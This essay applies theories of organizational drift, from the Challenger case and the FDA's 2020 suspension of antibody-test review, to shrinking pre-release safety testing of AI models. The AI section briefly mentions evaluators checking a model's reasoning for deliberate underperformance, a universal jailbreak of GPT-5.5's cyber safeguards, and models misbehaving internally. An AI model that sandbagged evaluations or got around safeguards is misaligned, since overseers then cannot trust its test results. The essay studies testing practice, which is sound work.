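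Vaughan argues that replacing the people involved is not enough. *This Is Not Normal* (Hond, 2025) quotes her conclusion that mistakes are "socially organized and systematically produced". After Challenger, NASA reviewed its list of critical parts, included engineers at every level of the readiness review and brought astronauts into management. It then came to accept that foam from the fuel tank broke off and hit the shuttle during launches, until one such strike destroyed Columbia.

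### Other accounts of drift

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978, eight years before the Challenger accident. His research began with public inquiries into three disasters, including the one at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of mining waste slid onto a school in 1966. He concluded that large disasters have an incubation period, during which events that contradict people's beliefs about hazards accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. A triggering event then exposes the gap between belief and reality, and people revise their beliefs and precautions.

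*Barry Turner* (Bills and colleagues, 2023) lists the reasons Turner gave for why people miss these events. They may concentrate on a "decoy", a visible problem that distracts them from a larger one. They may also dismiss complaints from outsiders, follow outdated precautions, or be reluctant to imagine the worst. Turner thought the last mistake before a disaster was relatively unimportant because so much had already gone wrong.

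NASA's engineers had noticed, measured and analyzed the O-ring erosion for years, so Vaughan's account fits that case better than Turner's. Turner's is more useful when the relevant facts are scattered among several organizations. It is also hard to say when an incubation period begins. A comment on the newsletter ccrm90 asks how far back an investigator should go and what rule should decide this. Without such a rule, a determined investigator can find an incubation period before almost any accident.

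Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, was more interested in the pressures on people at work. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and unsafe work. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But management's pressure to cut costs and workers' own attempts to save effort both push work toward the safety boundary.

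Backup safeguards can make it harder to see that standards have moved. If someone skips one safeguard and the others hold, there is no accident, so the shortcut appears safe. Whether it is safe depends on which shortcuts people elsewhere have taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, berths, schedules and crew working patterns all contributed. The people who made them were trying to do their own jobs efficiently and could not see the combined effect. Rasmussen thinks preventing the final error in such a case would probably only delay the accident until something else triggered it.

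Rasmussen also doubts some common remedies. A safety campaign pushes people away from the boundary only while it lasts. If engineers add a larger safety margin, people tend to use it up by working faster or taking more risk. He would rather make the boundary visible and let people practice working near it.

In Rasmussen's model, practice can get worse without anyone changing their mind about what is normal. A tired worker may know exactly what the rule requires and take a shortcut anyway. This suggests a way to tell Rasmussen's explanation from Vaughan's. If pressure on cost and workload is the main cause, practice should improve when an organization gets more time and money, but if people have come to believe in the lower standard, they should keep it even after the pressure eases.

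In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, examines how two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. Written orders called for fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had regularly flown in first. The fighter pilots expected to be the first in the area that morning. Snook uses the term "practical drift" for the way groups gradually move away from written procedures as they adapt their work to local needs. Each adaptation may be sensible and may cause no trouble while the groups work separately. The adaptations become dangerous when the groups suddenly have to coordinate, because each group expects the others to follow the original rules.

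In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker put more emphasis on the organizations that are supposed to prevent accidents. He argued that scarcity and competition push an organization toward failure in small steps, and that regulators and safety departments can contribute by approving those steps. One of his main examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. The threads had worn away in a mechanism that adjusted the aircraft's tail. Between 1987 and 1996, the airline had increased the time between lubrications from 500 flight hours to about 2,550 in four steps, with the regulator's approval. This is an especially clear example of gradual erosion because the fivefold change can be measured, whether or not anyone at the airline had noticed it.

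Dekker also stresses that drift consists of ordinary people doing ordinary work. He is probably right that investigators who look only for broken parts and broken rules will miss it. But defining drift as ordinary work makes his theory difficult to test, because most ordinary work does not end in disaster and the theory gives little guidance on how to recognize drift before an accident.

These accounts are compatible, and several of the processes they describe could be at work in one organization. They do suggest looking for different evidence, though:

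| Account | What drifts | What would especially support it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | People's sense of what is normal | People openly defend the lower standard, even after pressure eases |
| Turner | Beliefs about hazards, away from reality | Outsiders see warnings that insiders dismiss |
| Rasmussen | Everyday practice, toward less cost and effort | Practice follows changes in budgets and workload, and people use up new safety margins |
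| Snook | Each group's practice, away from written rules | Failure occurs when separate groups have to coordinate |
| Dekker | The whole system, including its overseers | Regulators and safety staff approve the small steps |

### Research outside the shuttle program

Since 1996, researchers have applied Vaughan's idea to many other workplaces. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and narrowed 147 papers to 33 about safety in high-risk industries. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine were about energy or industrial processing, and the other ten covered fields such as railways, aviation and firefighting, or had no specific industry. They left out papers that discussed only the shuttle accidents so they could focus on how the idea had developed elsewhere.

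Many of the examples are mundane. Some clinicians disconnect monitors before a patient has fully woken from anesthesia, which gets the operating room ready sooner. Firefighters skip safety checks before entering damaged buildings. On some rail journeys, drivers pass one cautionary signal after another, so they no longer learn much from them.

Sedlar and colleagues grouped what the papers they reviewed discussed into seven factors. People become used to the risk, production pressure encourages shortcuts, and badly designed procedures make compliance difficult. Leadership and workplace culture can make the shortcuts acceptable. People become confident when nothing bad happens, and organizations respond poorly to early warnings. The review also describes how new protective equipment can encourage people to abandon older precautions, much as Rasmussen would expect.

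The emphasis varied by industry. Eleven of the 14 healthcare papers discussed production pressure, but only three discussed people becoming used to risk, compared with eight of the nine energy and processing papers. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that a focus on individual blame may hide the issue in healthcare. The difference could also reflect what researchers in each field tend to write about.

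These figures count how many papers discussed a factor, so they do not measure what causes accidents. Most of the papers were conceptual or relied on accident reports and other secondary data. Sedlar and colleagues did not formally assess the quality of the papers, only one of them coded the text, and nobody had tested their model. They call for experiments and for studies of real workplaces. The review shows that many people find Vaughan's idea useful, but it gives much weaker evidence that the idea is correct.

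The meaning of "normalization of deviance" has also broadened. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, the joint departed from its design while people mostly followed their procedures. Sedlar and colleagues use the term for people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures without bad consequences. A clinician who disconnects a monitor early skips a safeguard, while an engineer who accepts an eroded seal has carried out the inspection but changed what counts as a pass. A checklist can reveal the clinician's departure but not the engineer's, because the engineer completed every required step.

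### How often does drift end harmlessly?

Researchers usually hear about drift because something terrible has happened, which makes it hard to know how dangerous drift is. Bills and colleagues quote the sociologist Charles Perrow, best known for *Normal Accidents* (1984), who objected that accident investigations examine "only systems that failed" and ignore similar systems that did not.

Suppose that ten out of 1,000 organizations suffer a disaster, and that investigators find earlier drift in nine of the ten. If 900 of the 1,000 had drifted, the disaster rate was 1 percent both among those that drifted (9 in 900) and among those that did not (1 in 100), so drift made no difference. If only 200 had drifted, the rates were 4.5 percent (9 in 200) and about 0.13 percent (1 in 800), so the organizations that drifted were 36 times as likely to have a disaster. Someone who read only the ten investigations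 would find drift in nine of them either way.

Harmless drift may be common. Bogard and colleagues, whose paper on the oil and gas industry Sedlar and colleagues reviewed, state that shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help a company meet its targets. This is partly why people normalize them. If most shortcuts quickly led to an accident, people would not have time to get used to them.

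This objection does not undermine Vaughan's main claim, which explains how people at NASA came to accept a risk. Memos, test results and interviews can show how their judgment changed without data on how many other organizations changed in the same way. Vaughan also notes that NASA grounded the shuttle for the cracked fuel duct but kept flying with eroded seals. This contrast suggests that ambiguous problems, which a system appears to tolerate, are more likely to be accepted as normal than obvious ones. But it cannot show how often accepting such a problem leads to disaster.

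Dillon and colleagues (2013), as described by Sedlar and colleagues, came closer to a solution by looking at anomaly reports from many shuttle missions, including the safe ones. Reports were far more common on early missions and declined before each of the two disasters. Dillon and colleagues think people had probably stopped reporting familiar problems rather than fixed them. That is plausible, but reports would also decline if the program were learning to fix its problems. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether the unreported problems were still happening.

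The first version of a rule may be too strict, and people should be able to relax it when they learn more. New evidence about the hazard, such as a test that covers the conditions in which the system will operate, is a good reason to relax it. The absence of an accident is a much weaker reason. Reviewers can guard against drift by comparing every exception with the original requirement as well as with the previous exception. This shows them how far the standard has moved, though not which standard is right.

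### Did Vaughan underestimate power?

Perrow objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture understated the role of power. On this view, explaining a decision by shared beliefs can make an act of domination, such as the overruling of Thiokol's engineers, look like an honest mistake.

In 1978, Turner wrote that powerful groups can decide which hazards an organization recognizes and which precautions it takes. People with less power may see a hazard but be unable to get the organization to act on it. Members of an organization can therefore appear to share a belief when some of them have only given up arguing against it.

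Many sociologists share Perrow's suspicion of explanations based on culture. Silbey (2009) observes that "safety culture" has become a popular explanation for technological failures but is largely absent from sociological scholarship. She names Perrow and Vaughan among the sociologists who are more critical of it. Vaughan's theory is more specific than the claim that NASA had a bad culture, because she traces particular decisions and connects them to budgets and the agency's structure.

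*Changing NASA* also gives power a larger role than Perrow's objection implies. Vaughan blames the White House and Congress for imposing goals without enough money to meet them, and criticizes the Rogers Commission for leaving both institutions out of its explanation. She also writes that managers' power stifled engineers' contributions, and that before both shuttle accidents, worried engineers fell silent when managers discouraged and intimidated them.

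This is a good answer to the charge that Vaughan ignored power, but it also limits her explanation. Engineers who fall silent because they are intimidated have not come to see the danger as normal, so normalization explains NASA's years of accepting erosion better than it explains the night before the launch.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If managers are overruling people who see the danger, protecting those people and giving them the authority to stop an operation would help. If nearly everyone has normalized the danger, this authority will achieve little, because people do not veto something they consider safe. The organization then needs someone who does not share its sense of what is normal and who can order independent tests.

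### Organizations that seem to resist drift

In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including the political scientist Todd La Porte began to study organizations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few serious accidents, which they called high-reliability organizations. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. If these organizations face the same pressures as others and still keep their standards, drift is not inevitable.

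*NASA Cultures*, the part of the book that contains Vaughan's chapter, summarizes what La Porte thinks these organizations need: strong technical skills, strict quality checks, backup systems and flexible operations. People close to the work must be able to make decisions, and the organization must reward those who find and report errors, without assigning blame. La Porte also emphasizes outside "watchers," such as congressional committees and investigating boards. These organizations aim for both high production and safety rather than putting safety above everything else, since a shuttle program also fails if it never launches.

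Rewarding people for reporting errors seems especially relevant to Vaughan's cycle, because it gives them a reason to keep mentioning a problem after it has become familiar. Outside observers can also compare current practice with the original standard. But some of the other advice carries risks. Backup systems can hide the failure of individual safeguards, as Rasmussen warned. Local decision-making can help people respond quickly to danger, but it is also how Snook's groups drifted apart.

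This research also has a selection problem, because researchers chose these organizations for having few accidents, just as others chose NASA for having a famous one. A good safety record may come from resisting drift or from luck. NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before the Challenger accident in January 1986. American nuclear weapons had never detonated by accident, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan described many close calls and argued that this record made the system look more reliable than it was.

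Perrow's theory is more pessimistic than La Porte's research. He argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems where small failures can interact in unexpected ways and spread before anyone can intervene. *Beyond Normal Accidents* criticizes high-reliability research such as La Porte's for oversimplifying the problems engineers face, and warns that some of that research's recommendations could lead to accidents. It also argues that Perrow is too pessimistic about what people can do to prevent accidents.

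The strongest reason to be cautious about high-reliability research may be that the organizations it describes get unusually good feedback. An aircraft carrier's crew handles many landings a day, and a bad landing is obvious to everyone on deck. NASA launched the shuttle a few times a year, and a damaged seal could still hold. An organization that operates rarely, or whose failures stay hidden, has far fewer chances to learn that its standard has slipped. High reliability is also hard to sustain, and according to the editors' summary of La Porte, researchers know least about how organizations can maintain it over decades.

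## What happens when a regulator suspends testing requirements overnight?

NASA's standards for the shuttle slipped over several years, but a regulator can drop a requirement in a day. On March 16, 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that companies could sell COVID-19 antibody tests without the review it normally requires. Many poor tests reached the market. On May 4, seven weeks later, the FDA told commercial manufacturers they would have to apply for review.

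An antibody test is used to check the blood for signs of past infection, and a diagnostic test is used to detect a current infection by checking for the virus itself. Both are products for sale, and the FDA's review of them corresponds to the release test of an AI model.

### A faster review for emergencies

Before selling a medical device, a company ordinarily has to give the FDA reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Full approval of a test takes an application of about 2,000 pages, according to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a report by the auditors who work for Congress. In a declared emergency, the FDA can instead grant an emergency use authorization, for which a manufacturer typically submits 100 to 200 pages. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the watchdog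 of the FDA's parent department, lists the four legal criteria:

1. The disease is serious or life-threatening.
2. The available evidence makes it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
3. It is also reasonable to believe that the product's benefits outweigh its risks.
4. No adequate, approved alternative is available.

Since 2004, the FDA has been able to attach conditions to an emergency authorization, such as a duty to report false results, and to revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria. In March 2020, the FDA suspended even this emergency review, which was already quicker and less demanding than its usual one.

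### Why the FDA feared delay

The FDA had good reason to worry about being too slow. On February 4 it authorized a diagnostic test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one day after CDC completed its application. But 26 public health laboratories had reported problems with one component by February 12, and the FDA later traced the problems to contamination during manufacturing. On February 21 the FDA learned that only seven of these laboratories were using the test. It did not authorize another test until February 29.

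Two of the associations that GAO consulted thought the authorization requirement might have held back the country's testing when testing mattered most. On February 24 the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some laboratories use tests they had developed themselves. Five days later the FDA agreed to let qualified laboratories start testing before it reviewed their tests. The laboratories had to check that their tests worked, notify the FDA and apply for authorization within 15 business days. Seven laboratories notified the FDA in the first week, and 245 had done so by May 11.

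The requirement was probably only part of the problem. According to the FDA, no developer except CDC submitted data from patient samples until the end of February. These samples were hard to get, and many laboratories did not know that they could apply for authorization. A faster review would not have fixed either of these. Still, a laboratory with a working test could not use it without permission, even while CDC's test was failing elsewhere.

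The new freedom also let faulty diagnostic tests into use. Of the first seven laboratories to use it, one withdrew its test because of contamination, and three others had problems with their tests' design or with the studies meant to show that the tests worked. The FDA later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications from laboratories. But the country had almost no diagnostic testing, so it had more to gain from accepting this risk than from accepting unreviewed antibody tests.

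### What the FDA set aside

Under the March 16 policy, the FDA chose not to enforce a legal requirement that remained in force, which GAO calls "enforcement discretion". RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, quotes the FDA as saying that it did "not intend to object" to antibody tests if the developer validated the test, notified the FDA and included warnings, for example that the FDA had not reviewed it. Developers of antibody tests, unlike those of diagnostic tests, did not have to apply for authorization afterwards. The policy took effect immediately, without public comment.

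The FDA mainly argued that errors in antibody tests seemed less dangerous because nobody was supposed to use the tests to diagnose an infection. Researchers wanted to use them to learn how far the virus had spread, and the FDA wanted its limited staff to concentrate on diagnostic tests. The law firm Mintz's *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020) also quotes the agency's claim that antibody tests were "less complex" than tests for the virus's genetic material.

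The FDA also meant to limit the tests to laboratories certified for complex work, whose staff could judge whether a test was good enough. It is unclear how well buyers understood this limit. According to GAO, the revised policy of May 4 stated it explicitly, and *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the March policy for not requiring certification.

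The policy also did not say when it would end. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, and Timothy Stenzel, who ran its diagnostics office, discussed the policy in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2021. According to the excerpts in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA's Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests*, they had planned to revisit it after authorizing "several" antibody tests, but the plan included no date or specific number of tests.

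### Seven weeks of open sale

Within two weeks, 37 commercial manufacturers had told the FDA that they planned to sell antibody tests, according to figures from the journal article reported by Fierce Biotech. By the end of April, 164 had done so. The FDA had authorized only 12 antibody tests by May 4, most of them in the preceding few days.

Established diagnostics companies were competing with sellers of scar lotion and "male enhancement powder". Some manufacturers falsely claimed that the FDA had approved their tests, or that the tests could diagnose a current infection. The FDA listed the unreviewed tests on its website, and West and colleagues argue that the listing made the tests look legitimate. Demand was also high because politicians were describing antibody tests as a way to reopen the economy. On March 31, 113 members of Congress urged the government to deploy them quickly.

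The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on antibody tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity (the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative) of 97 percent, but the true figure was close to 20 percent. When few people have had the disease, even a small shortfall in specificity can make a large share of positive results false.

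Suppose 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus, and a test detects 90 percent of past infections, or 45 of the 50. If its specificity is 95 percent, it also gives false positives to about 48 of the other 950, so slightly less than half of its positive results are correct. If its specificity is 20 percent, it gives 760 false positives, and fewer than 6 percent of its positive results are correct. Someone who relied on such a result could stop taking precautions without ever having had the virus.

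The government could identify very bad tests with a small panel of blood samples, without waiting for evidence of harm. Starting in March, the FDA worked with other agencies to help the National Cancer Institute check antibody tests independently. The institute assembled a panel of 30 blood samples with antibodies and 80 without. A test like Laredo's would be expected to fail on about 64 of the 80 negative samples. A test that got all 80 right would have a specificity of at least 96.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence (0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.963).

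By early 2021, the FDA had found that two-thirds of the authorization requests for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. This does not mean that two-thirds of all antibody tests on sale were inaccurate, because the institute did not choose its tests at random, and a good test can have inadequate data if its manufacturer studied it badly.

Nobody knows how much harm the tests did. According to GAO, the FDA did not track how many of the unreviewed tests were sold or used. By September 2021 it had identified only five reports of problems with unreviewed COVID-19 tests of any kind, but it did not clearly tell the developers of those tests that they had to report problems until that November.

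### Review returns, with exceptions

The FDA faced pressure from several directions to restore review. On April 9 a House subcommittee wrote to the FDA's commissioner about consumer fraud in antibody testing. Mintz describes the new policy of May 4 as a response to criticism from Congress and the public. Shah and Shuren, both senior FDA officials, argued in *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* that the balance of risks and benefits had changed because the FDA had authorized more tests and received the cancer institute's first results, which covered 13 test kits. Both explanations are plausible, since the FDA had new evidence from those results and the criticism gave it a reason to act quickly.

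Commercial manufacturers now had ten business days to apply for authorization. The FDA recommended that tests detect at least 90 percent of past infections and have a specificity of at least 95 percent, and said it would publicly identify manufacturers that failed to apply. By February 2021, it had sent 15 warning letters and placed 88 firms on an import alert, which lets officials stop products at the border. By July 2021, it had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list, some because their manufacturers had not fixed serious problems in time and others because their manufacturers had not applied.

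But the reversal was incomplete. A manufacturer could keep selling a test while the FDA considered its application, and one commercial antibody test stayed on the list for 359 days before the FDA refused to authorize it. Laboratories that developed their own antibody tests still did not have to apply. West and colleagues note that the FDA did not recall inaccurate tests that companies had already sold.

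Shuren and Stenzel later called the March policy "flawed" and wrote that, knowing what they now knew, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without review. They acknowledged that other factors might have encouraged the flood of tests, but wrote that "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen". MedTech Dive reports that they also blamed government officials for "touting" the tests as a way to reopen the economy. Their criticism is credible because they ran the offices responsible for these tests, although regulators also have an interest in finding review necessary. Their most useful proposal was that the government prepare, before the next outbreak, its own way to check tests, which would let regulators review tests faster instead of suspending review.

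### An exception with a legal way out

On March 28, 2020, the FDA also used its emergency powers to authorize hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for some hospitalized COVID-19 patients. It revoked the authorization on June 15, after concluding that the drug no longer met the legal criteria.

This was an exception to the ordinary standard for approving drugs, but the FDA still had to judge that a specific product met the criteria, and new evidence could show that this judgment was wrong. Under the antibody policy, the FDA had not reviewed most of the tests on sale, so it had no authorizations to revoke for those tests and had to change the policy itself. It could revoke the authorization of a test it had reviewed, and on June 16 it did so for a Chembio test that had performed poorly at the cancer institute.

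The hydroxychloroquine authorization lasted 79 days, compared with 49 for the original antibody policy, so the legal route did not lead to a faster reversal. One likely reason is that researchers need to follow patients to learn whether a drug works, whereas they can check an antibody test on stored blood. The legal route did lead to a more complete reversal, because the authorization ended entirely when the FDA revoked it.

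### Why the reversal was quick

The antibody policy fits four of the five markers of an emergency suspension fairly well. It was a single dated act, a pandemic triggered it, officials still judged the exception against the original requirement, and the main exception ended in May. It fits the fifth marker, a signature, less well because the FDA issued the policy as agency guidance rather than as a waiver signed by one person. But it was clear that the FDA was responsible, and the House subcommittee addressed its letter to the agency.

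The policy's date made it easy to compare the market before and after, and the FDA could not plausibly blame anyone else for issuing it. The failures were also measurable within weeks. NASA's managers, by contrast, renewed their waivers flight after flight while the damaged seals mostly held, so they had much less evidence that the exception was a mistake.

These conditions helped, but the FDA's own policies on diagnostic tests suggest they are not enough. The policy of February 29 also had a date, a responsible agency and measured failures. Yet the FDA kept adding diagnostic tests to its lists of unreviewed tests for more than 20 months, until November 15, 2021. Officials told GAO they thought the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits by the fall of 2020, when they had authorized nearly 300 tests. The delay was partly political. In August 2020 the FDA's parent department announced that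 the agency would no longer require review of tests that laboratories developed for their own use, and did not withdraw that decision until November 2021. But commercial diagnostic tests also stayed on the lists, and GAO found that the FDA had never set conditions for ending its exceptions.

The antibody exception was probably easier to end because the country needed those tests less and the fraud was more obvious. GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when such exceptions should begin and end, and the FDA has since issued guidance with formal criteria, according to CLP Magazine.

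One regulator's experience cannot show that emergency suspensions usually end. The antibody policy is well documented partly because it failed publicly and the officials responsible wrote about their mistake. Officials are less likely to write about a suspension that quietly becomes permanent, and people may eventually stop calling it a suspension. Congress was also watching as the FDA corrected its policy on other organizations' products, whereas an AI company that skips its own tests in an emergency may have no outside body that can order it to resume them. To estimate how often suspensions end, researchers would need to record them when they begin, before anyone knows how they will turn out.

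## Are AI models tested less with each release?

Gradual erosion has no date that anyone can look up, as the FDA's suspension of review did, so finding it requires measuring the same thing at each release. This is difficult for AI models because "less testing" can mean several things. A company might allow fewer calendar days before launch, assign fewer staff hours, or publish its results late. It might cut outside testers' access, or let them test an early version and then release a different one. And if it repeats last year's tests on a much more capable model, it may learn less from the same effort.

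These measures can move in opposite directions, even for one model. Outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, worked on GPT-4o for about two and a half months before OpenAI launched it in May 2024. OpenAI fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and published its safety report 87 days after the launch.

### Ten releases

Many companies let outsiders test a model without saying for how long. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the durations that companies and evaluators have made public, mostly from system cards, the safety reports that companies publish about their models. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the list is useful as a lead but not authoritative. The table combines the list with press reports and two system cards, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024)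 and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means that these sources give no answer, though the model may still have been tested.

| Release | Testing time before release | Version tested | Safety report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | About seven months from first recruiting outside experts | — | System card |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) | About two and a half months for red-teamers; one week for catastrophic risks | Various snapshots, for red-teamers | 87 days after launch |
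| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | — | — | 22 days after launch |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Three weeks for METR; days for some others | Early versions, for some testers | System card |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | — | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, February 2026) | Three working days for the UK institute; one week for its US counterpart | Two pre-release versions, for Apollo | System card |
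| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026; not open to the public) | — | — | — |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, April 2026) | Eight days for the biosecurity group SecureBio | Two pre-release versions | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Three days for Apollo | Near-final | On launch day |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, September 2026) | — | — | — |

The rows measure different things, so the apparent fall in testing time from seven months at the top to three days at the bottom is not a like-for-like comparison. GPT-4's seven months began when OpenAI started recruiting outside experts, and its card does not give the length of time any of them had access. Astra's three days are the time that one evaluator had. The list, compiled by miclchen, also includes only models with a published duration. It has no entry for any xAI model, so it cannot show whether outsiders tested Grok 4 for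 months or not at all.

Following one evaluator across several releases gives a fairer comparison. METR had about a week each with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in February 2025. It then had three weeks with OpenAI's o3 in April and two weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six of them working days, and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months later. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a week with each Opus model. METR's testing time therefore rose and then fell partway back, the UK institute's roughly halved in working days, and the US center's stayed the same. Each series has too few releases to show a trend.

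According to miclchen, the EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Most of these periods were shorter. METR had three weeks with o3, or 15 business days. The UK institute's time with Claude Opus 4.6 was 15 percent of the recommended minimum.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Three people familiar with the events told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The Sun Journal reprinted the story in July 2024. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun. Testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

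A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs these tests, confirmed that the team had one week but said this was long enough to complete them. The team had practiced in the weeks before and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the team and company leaders had also agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

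The fallback was a sensible precaution because it made a bad result easier to act on. A team that can only pass a model or cancel a launch is under much more pressure to pass it. Still, the tests had to fit the schedule, which is the usual form of production pressure.

The people involved still saw the short schedule as an exception. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners but promised more time in future. The preparedness team member admitted the timing had been "squeezed" and recalled the team saying afterward, "Let's not do it again."

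### The Financial Times report

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing much further. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate new models, with fewer resources than before. GPT-4's testers had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

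One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test of a few days using the same methods would probably have missed those abilities.

Two other complaints concerned which models were tested. OpenAI had committed to checking whether its models could become more dangerous after fine-tuning, which is further training on specialized data, such as data about biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini described what GPT-4o could do after fine-tuning but gave no such result for newer models. Testers also worked on checkpoints, which are versions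 saved while a model is still being developed. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the released model might behave differently.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

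The reply about automation is plausible for tests that software can run and score. It is less convincing for GPT-4, because OpenAI asked outside experts to probe that model and see what they found. But GPT-4 may be a misleading baseline, since part of the six months before its release was spent recruiting those experts and collecting their general feedback rather than measuring the model.

The report also seems to describe some testers better than others, since METR had three weeks with o3. Press coverage sometimes made the decline look steadier than it was. TechCrunch published an article on METR's limited time with o3, which All Global News reposted as *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*. TechCrunch had to clarify that METR had not meant to suggest it had less time with o3 than with o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model.

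In 2024, OpenAI staff said they should not repeat the week of testing they gave GPT-4o, but in 2025 Heidecke, a senior manager, defended fast testing as a reasonable balance. Vaughan's theory predicts this kind of change, in which people come to defend the lower standard. Better automation could also have given Heidecke good reasons to change his mind, and these accounts don't show which explanation is right.

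### What outside testers have received since

In some respects, outside testing of OpenAI's models has become deeper since early 2025, the period the Financial Times described. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing several versions of it with more than 70 experts, although miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor. In *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR calls its work on GPT-5 a big step forward. METR used an AI model to search GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about anything that could make the results misleading.

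Three months later, METR used a similar approach to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and published a dated log, which shows that an evaluation's length can be a poor measure of how much testing was done. METR received one checkpoint on November 4 and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on November 14. METR describes the evaluation as lasting two weeks, but the main results come from after the bug notice, so the first eight days contributed little to them.

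In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version without the usual restrictions, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also told METR about times the model had misbehaved inside the company. This largely resolves the complaint about checkpoints, at least for METR and this model. But OpenAI kept the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns the public not to treat its work as formal oversight.

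Apollo Research has had less time. It received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second checkpoint two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. In September 2026 it had three days with Astra, but it had fast access to a version with visible reasoning on only two of those days.

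The testing of GPT-5.5 shows that outside testers can find a serious fault and still not know whether the released product is safe. The UK institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting around the safeguards on dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault, but the institute could not confirm that, and more days with the earlier version would not have helped.

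### Late safety reports

It is easier to find out when a company published a safety report than how carefully it tested its models. OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that carries out research online, on February 2, 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI published the tool's system card weeks later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14 before publishing a safety report for it.

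Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free on March 25, 2025, without publishing anything about safety tests. On April 3, its head of product for Gemini explained that Google considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. A spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report would follow. Google published the report, which it calls a model card, 22 days after the release. Fortune quoted Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, calling the six-page card "meager".

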